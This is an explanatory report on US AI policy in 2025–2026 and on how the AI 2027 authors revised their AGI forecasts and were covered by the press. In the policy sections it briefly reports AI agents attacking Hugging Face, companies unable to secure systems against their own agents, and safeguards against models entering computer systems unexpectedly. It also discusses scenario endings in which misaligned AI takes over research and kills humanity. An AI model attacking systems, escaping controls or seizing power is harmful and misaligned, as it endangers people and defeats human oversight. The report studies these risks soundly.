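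Kasten described conversations he had come across. His post is useful evidence of the mood, but a single post can't show how many people shared it or whether any of them had power over policy. Transformer was making a prediction a week after the launch. Both had reason to worry about people losing interest in AI risk, and may have been quick to see signs of it.

The *Financial Times* quoted a think-tank researcher from outside that group, whom Obsolete also quotes. The researcher said the administration's effort to help other countries adopt American AI was a major departure from earlier policy, probably because of a changed view of how likely a rapid takeoff was. This is the most direct claim that beliefs about AGI affected policy, and it is plausible, because a government that expects a rapid takeoff has more reason to keep powerful technology at home. But the export effort was part of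 the July plan, so officials who doubted a rapid takeoff must have doubted it before GPT-5.

Mowshowitz made the same point about dates that August. He called the botched launch only the latest talking point for officials who had already decided on their course. In May, three months before the launch, they had agreed to supply large numbers of AI chips to the United Arab Emirates, so GPT-5's reception could not have caused that decision.

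Advocates also had little influence on the administration before the plateau claim spread. In June 2025, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing where speakers raised loss of control and existential risk. The recommendations it then sent to the commerce secretary left out both, according to Mowshowitz, though they did warn that China might share advanced AI with terrorists.

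Some of the hostility to safety advocates was unrelated to forecasts of AI progress. In his interview, Ball said his impression had been that people in the Biden administration used those worried about catastrophic risk as "useful idiots" for a political agenda. A Republican official who believed that would distrust the advocates even if AGI seemed close.

The plateau reading is therefore very unlikely to have caused the main decisions of 2025. Sacks may well still have sincerely thought that GPT-5 confirmed what he already believed, since people often find evidence convincing when it supports a policy they already want. The order of events can't show whether officials believed the plateau reading was a further reason for their policies or used it as a pretext.

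They also can't show what officials would have done without the plateau reading. Perhaps the December order would have been narrower, or someone in the White House who worried about AGI would have argued harder. Mowshowitz feared that officials would stop preparing for AGI at all. That would not produce an order or a vote in Congress, so it could have happened without appearing in any chronology. Only internal documents or frank accounts from the people involved could establish how large the effect was.

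### How official concern returned in 2026

Any effect the plateau reading had on the mood in Washington had worn off by the middle of 2026, mainly because AI models had become good at hacking. By early July, the government had intervened against Mythos and GPT-5.6, so an administration whose AI adviser had called imminent AGI a harmful distraction was now deciding which models companies could release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face later that month, adding to a concern that already existed.

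Alarm about extinction reached the wider public in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's alignment teams, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that prominent researchers had given similar odds for years, but it says that since 2025 AI had become much more autonomous and much better at hacking and at speeding up AI research. Americans were also already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres.

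On 29 September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord's main measures as internal and external safety auditors, and says it leaves room for later regulation. Trump has called for "self-policing". He also used the occasion to support rapid data centre expansion, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported, so the administration was not trying to slow the industry down.

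After testifying to Congress in the summer of 2025, Clark warned that there was only a short time to agree on sensible federal rules before an accident or misuse led to "a reactive and likely bad regulatory response". Accidents did happen, and the federal response was reactive, but it contained no binding rules.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is to coordinate federal AI policy, keep the United States in the lead and protect Americans' interests. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, or until about 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". Sacks had stepped down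 from his post by then, but he and Huang were still advising the president, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

The Justice Department followed with its own task force, which it set up in a memo of 13 October and announced on 5 November. According to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force's duties include coordinating prosecutions of foreign states, criminals and companies that misuse AI. But it also takes over the work of challenging state AI laws from a task force that the department formed in January, following Trump's December order, and it will advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation".

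The White House became more worried about AI but not much more willing to regulate it. Trump argued in 2026 that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage. Vice President JD Vance had argued in 2025, before GPT-5, that the United States might be unable to pause on its own even if powerful AI became destabilising, because China could leap ahead. That argument is compatible with AGI being close and dangerous. Officials who accepted it had never needed a plateau to justify opposing regulation, so they could keep opposing it after the plateau reading became hard to believe.

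Congress moved further than the White House. In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan announced a switch to floor preemption, which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. The rewritten bill would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new AI models with little human involvement, according to a *Politico* report cited by Lau and colleagues. That requirement targets the first step of the takeoff that Sacks had treated as disproven. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

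Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections. That month, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its more than two dozen members plan to investigate serious AI incidents and write bills. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Nat Purser, who works at an institute that wants mandatory audits of the leading AI developers, told AP that she was more optimistic about federal regulation than a year earlier, because the public was more engaged and states had been passing laws. But at the start of December there was still no comprehensive federal AI law. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia planned to bring his Utah bill back.

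On 3 December officials met the accord's signatories and announced the first deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to do the following:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models, and announce a process for making sure that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
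- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to have an independent committee of the board review the company's compliance.

A company that misses these dates will have broken a public promise to the president, but it won't have broken any law.

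## How and why did the AI 2027 authors change their dates?

By January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, both had median dates for AGI about three and a half years later than the earliest they held in 2025. Lifland moved his date mostly because he and others found faults in the project's forecasting model. Kokotajlo moved his partly because of better modelling and partly because progress was slower than he had expected. In 2026 both moved their dates earlier again, reversing nearly half of the delay.

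### The medians

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) collects the forecasts both men have made over the years. They define AGI as AI that can match or beat the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | |
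| February 2025 | 2028 | |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | | 2033 |
| August 2025 (GPT-5 released) | End of 2029 | |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The dates in the last row are approximate. They are January's dates minus a year and a half, which is how far both medians had moved according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

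Kokotajlo had kept his date at 2027 since December 2022. He changed it to 2028 in February 2025, six months before GPT-5 came out, so the model's reception can't have prompted that change. He credited an argument that Lifland and another co-author, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing, and added that "the pretraining slowdown" had probably shaped his intuitions. He had therefore already partly accounted for the trend that Newport and Marcus wrote about that August.

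Kokotajlo's largest single change, from 2028 to the end of 2029, came in the month of GPT-5's release. He announced it after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, who was revising his own forecast in light of GPT-5 at about that time. GPT-5 probably contributed to Kokotajlo's change, although he did not say how much.

When *AI 2027* came out, its scenario was a year ahead of Kokotajlo's median. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, that the story's dates matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in 2024, and that moving everything to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. In a comment on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, one of the *AI 2027* authors wrote that it was too late to rewrite the story, "so we just published it anyway". They did add a footnote saying that their medians were somewhat later than the scenario.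 But readers remember a title much better than a footnote, and keeping the dates caused them a good deal of trouble later.

Before Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their dates back in 2025, both had moved them decades earlier. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. In November 2020 he gave a 50% chance that humanity would pass a "point of no return" by 2030, and his median has stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030 ever since. Lifland's median fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in 2022 and 2038 in January 2024, so even his latest date, 2035, was much earlier than his estimate two years before. A sceptic could reasonably give little weight to forecasts that move by decades, but that is a good reason to distrust any single year, including a late one.

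### How the April 2025 model reached its dates

AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied *AI 2027*, estimates when the leading company will have a "superhuman coder", rather than forecasting AGI directly. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The authors chose this milestone because they expected it to speed up AI research enough to bring AGI soon afterwards.

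They used two methods. The first extends METR's time horizons:

1. Start with the best model's 80% time horizon, which was 15 minutes in early 2025.
2. Estimate how fast it grows. The central estimate was a doubling every 4.5 months. The authors gave roughly equal weight to a steady pace and to an accelerating one, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.
3. Decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of human work, and Lifland chose ten years.
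4. Add a few months for making the system fast and cheap, then shorten the total to allow for AI's help with the research along the way.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with different values drawn at random, to get a spread of dates.

The second step matters most. If a working year is 2,000 hours, these are the times from early 2025 before the adjustments in step 4:

| | Jurkovic: 1.5 months of work | Lifland: 10 years of work |
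|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed | 10 | 16 |
| Time at a steady pace | 45 months | 73 months |
| Time if each doubling is 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months |

Lifland required a horizon 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. Reaching it would take more than two extra years at a steady pace, but only eight extra months on the accelerating curve.

Lifland gave two reasons on AXRP to expect acceleration. First, an AI that is better than people at everything should succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon should eventually be infinite, which steady doubling can never achieve. Second, he thinks that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, because an AI that can plan and correct its mistakes for a century already has most of the skills it needs for longer tasks. Both reasons are plausible, but neither establishes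 when the acceleration should begin.

The authors preferred the second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It first estimates when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's set of research problems. It then adds the time AI will need to become able to handle longer projects, along with separate estimates for the other differences between doing well on a benchmark and replacing an engineer, such as the far larger amount of code in real software. The central estimates were about 18 months for longer projects and about 24 months for everything else, again before allowing for AI's help with the research.

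The two methods gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the model might be missing something. He added a year to get 2031 for AGI. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, had a median of 2033 for a superhuman coder, compared with Jurkovic's 2028, according to Schwarz in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*. The forecast's contributors therefore disagreed by five years on the day it came out, but they agreed, as *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* puts it, on "a substantial chance of superhuman coding arriving in 2027".

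### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of this model after reading its description and code. titotal first criticized the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of doublings will fit within 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2028 regardless of where it starts. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

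A forecast has a serious problem if it barely changes depending on whether today's AI can work for 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The authors had also treated the 10% as certain, though it was one of the numbers that most affected the model's result.

titotal then ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past. The formula for AI's help with research implied that AI had already made research far faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the effect was only 3 to 30%. This mattered a great deal, because without that help the median from Lifland's version of the second method was four years later. titotal also found that the curve the authors had fitted to RE-Bench scores did not feed into the simulation, which used dates that the forecasters had estimated themselves.

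The most general objection was that the data could not settle the question. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's results, and both fitted about equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of a few months.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* conceded some errors. Fixing everything pointed out by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the time-horizon method's median from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's estimates. The project paid titotal a $500 bounty but rejected most of the criticisms and denied that the model was bad. Its members wrote that the alternative to modelling was "vibes", and they thought it better to have both.

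titotal showed that the model's dates depended more on the authors' assumptions than on the data. That doesn't make late dates more likely than early ones, since the data didn't rule out the early ones either. titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted the evidence, endorsing none of them, and most reached a superhuman coder within ten years. titotal's advice was to prefer plans that would work under extreme uncertainty, and Lifland largely agreed with that.

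### The December 2025 model

The project published a replacement, the AI Futures Model, on 31 December 2025. The most important change was a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding. The old model's estimate of this had failed titotal's backward test.

A small change in that estimate can change the forecast date substantially. Suppose the remaining progress would take 60 months without AI's help, and that half of it comes from better software and half from more computing power, which AI does not yet speed up. If AI doubles the pace of software research on average, overall progress is 1.5 times as fast and takes 40 months. With an average speedup of only 20%, it is 1.1 times as fast and takes almost 55 months.

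The new model also projects time horizons from "effective compute" instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by a factor for more efficient algorithms and data. Lifland told AXRP that investment and the number of researchers can't keep growing at their recent pace into the 2030s. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, progress should slow, which gives the forecast a long tail of late dates.

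The authors kept the accelerating curve, the idea that titotal had attacked most. Lifland raised its probability from 45% in the old model to about 90% in the new one. But he replaced the old model's falsely precise estimate of the acceleration with a wide range, including some accelerations so slight that each doubling takes 99% as much additional effective compute as the last, which makes little difference in practice.

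The milestone also changed, from a superhuman coder to an Automated Coder, which is an AI that the leading company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. The new standard is somewhat easier to meet, so comparing the old and new dates directly understates the delay.

Lifland adjusted the model's results by hand, moving the Automated Coder about a year and a half later. He moved AGI a year and a half earlier because the model left out AI's effects on chip design and the wider economy.

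Both men still thought an early date was possible after they moved their forecasts later. In the AXRP interview, before the April 2026 update, Lifland said he thought Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Lifland himself gave an Automated Coder roughly the same chance of arriving by then, and about a 25% chance of not arriving until the late 2030s or later.

### Corrections or new evidence?

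The modelled date in Lifland's coding forecast moved about three years later, and repairs to the old time-horizon method account for more than two of those years. The repairs moved that method's median by 27 months, to November 2029. The new model, with his estimates, gave a date of about the second half of 2030. That date is inferred from his own January 2026 median of early 2032, which he had set a year and a half later than the model's.

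His AGI dates followed much the same pattern. In July he moved the date to 2033, which he attributed to corrections and to "downlift", presumably meaning METR's finding that AI tools had slowed experienced developers down. In November he moved it to 2035, which he attributed to early results from the new model. Of these reasons, only the METR trial is new evidence about AI.

Kokotajlo's reasons were more mixed. FutureSearch quotes him citing "improved timelines models & slightly slower than expected progress in general". In November he wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario, which was compatible with the steady pace METR measured.

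The revisions still partly support the critics. If mistakes in a model can make its forecast more than two years too early, its original dates deserved much less confidence than its charts and simulations encouraged. But the revisions don't support the claim that the authors moved their dates because they had seen AI stall.

### Earlier dates in 2026

On 2 April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project gave four main reasons:

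- It switched to METR's expanded set of tasks.
- It added results from Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- Both men shortened their estimate of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The first three reasons are mostly about data, and the last is a judgement. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at Kokotajlo's new pace, so the judgement could account for up to a third of the change in his forecast. The data also had problems, because the apparent acceleration depended heavily on METR's very uncertain estimate for Opus 4.6.

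Besides benchmarks, the authors cited the revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. They also noted that some researchers at AI companies still expected automated research even sooner than the authors did, but gave this little weight.

In its next update, on 16 August, the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again. It had long worried that nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, so it added two other ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the authors trust most, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

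In its simplest version, the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months remaining = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the uplift today, U is the uplift at which coding counts as automated, and D is the number of months in which u − 1 doubles. Kokotajlo estimated that u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5. With these values, u − 1 must double about 4.2 times, which takes about 21 months and puts automated coding in the spring of 2028.

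The result depends less on today's uplift than one might expect. Even Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, which would mean that AI barely helps, gives a date in the spring of 2030. Doubling D to ten months has nearly the same effect. The most important assumption is that growth continues at all, through a long stretch that nobody has yet observed.

The evidence for D is weak. In surveys, Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25 with a model released in September 2025 and of 4 with Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later. Taken literally, those answers mean that u − 1 doubled every two months. But the first survey covered only heavy users of Claude Code, and developers in METR's trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. The authors allowed for some of this, and Kokotajlo settled on five months partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was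 slower than the surveys suggested.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own inputs.

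Brendan Halstead, who gave his own forecast for the first time in August, thought the model was overconfident. With his inputs, it gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%.

The August update also changed the forecasts to assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Earlier forecasts had been unclear about this. If a law or treaty delays AGI, the new forecasts will not have been wrong, but anyone estimating when AGI will actually arrive would need to add time for that possibility. By late November 2026 the AI Futures Project had published no further update to its timelines.

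### How *AI 2027* compared with events

The authors have also graded the scenario itself, beginning in February 2026 with a post on its predictions for 2025. They compare actual progress on various measures with the progress predicted in the scenario. If something that *AI 2027* places 12 months after publication takes 16 months, progress has been 75% as fast as in the scenario.

In April 2026 they used a figure of about 65%. By August they put it at 70 to 90%, depending on which measures they counted and how they averaged them. Part of the increase may come from a change in the grading, because they had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power since April. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

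AI 2027 predicted early 2026 well, in a chapter titled "Coding Automation". It also put Chinese companies about six months behind the American leader, and its authors' preferred estimate of the real gap was seven months.

AI 2027 was less accurate about mid-2026. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring chips, but the authors saw no sign that this had happened. The story's leading company is secure against cybercriminals and disloyal employees. The authors doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached that level, since neither was yet secure against its own AI agents. They had also overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers when the story begins. Their biggest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. Public concern is weak evidence about the speed of AI progress, so including it probably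 makes the overall figure look worse than it should.

The authors graded their own work, and another grader might choose less flattering measures. Their grades also cover only the part of the scenario before AI takes over research, so the takeoff remains untested.

### Other forecasters

Several other forecasters became more cautious in 2025. According to FutureSearch, Jurkovic's median forecast for AGI had moved to the end of 2029 by January 2026. It noted that he, Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved closer to its own, later forecast. After GPT-5, Greenblatt concluded that the fastest scenarios were less likely. In October, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that there was "some over-prediction going on in the industry". FutureSearch (2025) contrasted his timeline of about a decade with *AI 2027*.

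Jack Clark of Anthropic held firm that August with his forecast of powerful AI by the end of 2026.

All these dates are less precise than they may seem. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster claimed to hold views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then checked the numbers and reported being close to Lifland on both milestones. The forecaster added, "My views aren't that stable on reflection".

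## How were the revised forecasts received?

Sceptics and newspapers mostly treated the later dates as a retreat, and several newspapers made the change look much bigger than it was. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI became later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Readers who relied on the newspapers could easily have thought the forecast had slipped by seven years. "AI 2027" made that mistake easy because the year in its title was earlier than either man's median.

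### The November post

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He added that his team's timelines had already been longer than 2027 when the scenario was published and were now "a bit longer still". His own estimate was around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty.

Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. That was roughly true, since a median around 2030 means about even odds of AGI by then. But Marcus's range started in 2033, so they still disagreed about how likely an early date was. Marcus also declared that AGI was "NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term", which ends in January 2029. Kokotajlo had not conceded this, and a few months later he apparently still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving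 by the end of 2027.

Marcus had been more careful when *AI 2027* came out. He wrote that the scenario was conceivable, but that the future was far more likely to turn out differently. That is true of any story with so many details, and the authors agree. Lifland told AXRP that they had tried to get the most important points right and then filled in specifics they knew were unlikely. They gave perhaps a 10 or 20% chance that AI would end up with the particular goals it has in the story. Marcus's point was already correct before anyone revised a date, and the revision added little to it.

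Marcus's claim about policy is weaker. He wrote that the United States had based its national policy on the idea of imminent AGI, and he described Sriram Krishnan as "frankly pissed that he was sold a bill of goods". But Krishnan had called imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong" about two months earlier, so he can hardly have been relying on it. The best evidence for Marcus's claim is that Vice President Vance had read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), but that doesn't show that policy was based on it.

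Marketing AI Institute's *Moving Back the Timeline for AGI. Here’s Why* reported that some policy advisers who welcomed the news were harsher, and called the original scenario fearmongering. The article itself was sympathetic, but it gave "around 2030" as the authors' "new consensus" when Lifland's median was 2035. Much of the later confusion also came from treating several people's forecasts as one.

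"Somewhat slower" has held up better than "postponed". The forecasters' own lowest estimate, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), is that progress is at 70% of the scenario's pace. Even at that pace, the takeoff, which the scenario places about two years after its publication, would be delayed by months.

### The January headlines

The Guardian reported the AI Futures Project's new forecasting model in early January under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, apparently a reprint of that article, begins by reporting that an expert has "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". It reports that the forecast for autonomous coding moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and gives 2034 as the new date for superintelligence.

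The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported the delay alongside a warning from Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford who disagreed with the project's dates but thought the danger was real. The article gave "about a three-year delay" and a new date of 2034 for superintelligence, but it also said the original scenario reached superintelligence in 2027. These figures are inconsistent, because a three-year delay from 2027 would give 2030.

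Inc went furthest, claiming in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) that Kokotajlo had "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In the scenario, superintelligence arrives only in December 2027, and humanity dies in just one of the endings, in 2030. Nothing in the plot explains the April date, though the scenario came out in April 2025.

Trade sites repeated the story within days. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) carried the headline "Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity’s End". TechCentral.ie used the same dates as the Guardian except for the worse fictional ending. The Guardian said AI kills everyone by mid-2030 in that ending, while TechCentral.ie said the mid-2030s, about five years later.

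### What the authors corrected

The AI Futures Project responded with a post that accused five outlets of three main errors:

| Error | Outlets |
|---|---|
| Implying that the authors had been confident about 2027 | Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old most likely year with a different kind of estimate | Guardian, Independent, Daily Mirror, Washington Post |
| Presenting a result from Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view | Guardian, Independent, Daily Mirror, Washington Post |

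The complaint about confidence is clearly right about Inc. but only partly fair to the Guardian, whose article did mention that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines. The phrase "most likely" can mislead because in ordinary English it implies that something will probably happen, while a forecaster who spreads the probability over several decades may give the most likely year less than a 20% chance. A commenter on the correction suggested that the authors adopt a fixed vocabulary for levels of probability. Printing the percentage beside the year would also work.

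The confusion over settings came from the project's website, where visitors can run the model with different inputs. The site originally opened with Lifland's inputs because he was the model's lead author, and the explanation beside the graph named him. Journalists still attributed the results to Kokotajlo, probably because he was much better known. The newspapers took their date of 2034 from this display. Inc also presented 2034 as Kokotajlo's forecast, so the authors could have listed it under this error too. They have since changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's inputs.

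Some coverage also made it sound as if the authors had withdrawn a prediction of human extinction in 2030, a mistake they did not list. The Guardian and the Independent both pointed out that the new forecast had no date for the destruction of humanity, and Inc wrote that Kokotajlo now "doesn’t know if and when" it would happen. But the 2030 extinction was an event in one ending of a story, and the timelines forecast that accompanied the story had no extinction date either. Lifland told AXRP that he thought it less than 50% likely that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, and that many of the authors had been close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

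Both the Guardian and the Independent also printed Kokotajlo's statement that his team's timelines were longer than 2027 at publication. That statement undermined the comparison, but it appeared only after the headline and opening paragraphs had given the opposite impression.

In a comment under AI Futures Project's post on LessWrong, one author said they had written to each publication's contact address. Only one publication replied, and it denied that its article contained any mistake.

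### How a forecast can slip without changing

Comparing a mode with a median is the easiest of these errors to make. Suppose a forecaster gives these chances of AGI arriving in each year:

| Year | Chance of AGI in that year | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 13% | 36% |
| 2029 | 9% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| Later or never | 47%, spread thinly | 100% |

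A forecaster may think 2027 is the most likely year for AGI even though her cumulative probability passes 50% only in 2030. If she publishes a story set in 2027 for that reason, and a reporter asks for her median nine months later, she will answer "2030". The reporter may then write that she has pushed her forecast back three years, although she hasn't changed any of her numbers.

The website displayed the date the model produces when every input has its median value. That date is neither the mode nor the median of the whole forecast, and it can be far from the median. Suppose AGI requires two separate steps, and each is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 10 years. The median for each step is 2 years, so adding the medians gives 4 years. But five of the nine equally likely combinations include at least one 10-year step, so the median total is 11 years.

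The newspapers' 2034 date was neither Kokotajlo's forecast nor Lifland's, though the gap was smaller for Lifland. He told AXRP that his median for superintelligence was probably 2036.

### How far the dates really moved

Part of the apparent delay was real. How much depends on which comparison a newspaper made:

| What is compared | Earlier date | January 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence in the scenario, and in the model with Lifland's inputs | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
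| Kokotajlo's old mode and new median for AGI | 2027 | December 2030 | About 3½ years |
| Kokotajlo's old and new medians for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Lifland's old and new medians for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3½ years |

Only the last two rows compare equivalent forecasts. Both men's most likely years moved less than their medians did. According to Lifland, their most likely years were around 2028 or 2029 in early 2026, a shift of one or two years for Kokotajlo.

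The authors accused the Washington Post of comparing Kokotajlo's old mode with his new median. That comparison was a mistake, but it added only one year, the gap between his mode and median in April 2025. The other two and a half years were a real change in his forecast. The seven-year comparison is much worse, because it compares a date in a story with the output of a model that used someone else's inputs. The press correctly reported that the authors had become less confident about an early date, but greatly overstated the size of the change.

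### The title

The forecasters admitted that the comparison was "tricky" because they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. Critics could fairly go further and argue that a scenario called *AI 2027* that describes events month by month looks like a prediction about 2027, regardless of the caveats in its footnotes.

*Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, was more open about this than the scenario. It answers "Sort of no" to the question of whether the team really expected things to move so fast. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because "it would be annoying to change".

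In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a well-received essay called *What 2026 Looks Like*, and he saw the new scenario as a way to finish that story. When the team held a survey to choose its title, his first choice was *What 2027 Looks Like*. He has since said that only his third choice, *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, would have been better than the title they used.

On LessWrong, one critic thought the title *AI 2027* had sacrificed credibility for short-term attention. The authors replied that they would probably have changed it if he had told them before publication. Another reader argued that the title hardly mattered, because nobody would complain about it if AI had clearly transformed the world by the end of 2027, and calling the scenario *AI 2029* would not have helped if it hadn't. This overlooks the possibility that AGI arrives slightly later, for example in 2030. The authors would then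 have been roughly right about its importance, but the title would have made them easy to dismiss in 2028 and 2029.

The misreading also began well before the revisions, among people who took the scenario seriously. Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, introduced Kokotajlo on his podcast, Interesting Times, as the author of a forecast suggesting that "some kind of machine god may be with us" by 2027. Lifland accepts that the scenario's name helped focus people on the date more than the team had expected. He thinks the overall effect was still good, because many people came to see that AGI could arrive soon.

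Lifland said the team wrote two endings partly because a single ending might make it seem more confident than it was. But the endings split only after AI has taken over most of the research in 2027, so they convey uncertainty about whether humanity survives, but not about when the danger comes.

A few months after publication, a LessWrong reader asked Kokotajlo whether the scenario had honestly reflected his opinions, since his dates had moved so soon. He said it had, explaining that the team finished a draft in December 2024 and spent the following months editing it, and that he had mentioned his slightly longer timelines in interviews and in the footnote. His median was still 2027 that December, which supports his answer. The answer applies less well to the team as a whole. Lifland's median at the time was 2032, so the scenario did not describe what he thought would probably happen.

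In 2025, another reader urged the authors to publicize their later dates prominently, perhaps by renaming the scenario. Otherwise, the reader warned, people would discover the change late and conclude that the authors were adjusting their predictions after the fact. The authors shared this worry but thought that renaming had significant drawbacks and would only repeat what they had said from the start. They planned instead to publish a second scenario set around Lifland's median. The January headlines suggest that the reader was right about the danger, though a new name might have produced the same headlines sooner.

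### Was it a retreat?

Paul Roetzer, who runs the Marketing AI Institute, thought the new dates mainly showed how uncertain everyone was. He prefers ranges to single years, and his own for AGI was 2026 to 2030. He also worried that companies would treat a later date as permission to stop preparing.

Forecasters should change their forecasts when the evidence changes. Kokotajlo and Lifland published their old numbers, including embarrassing ones, and gave reasons for most of the changes. Few of their critics have left a record that anyone could check in the same way; Krishnan, for example, never gave a date.

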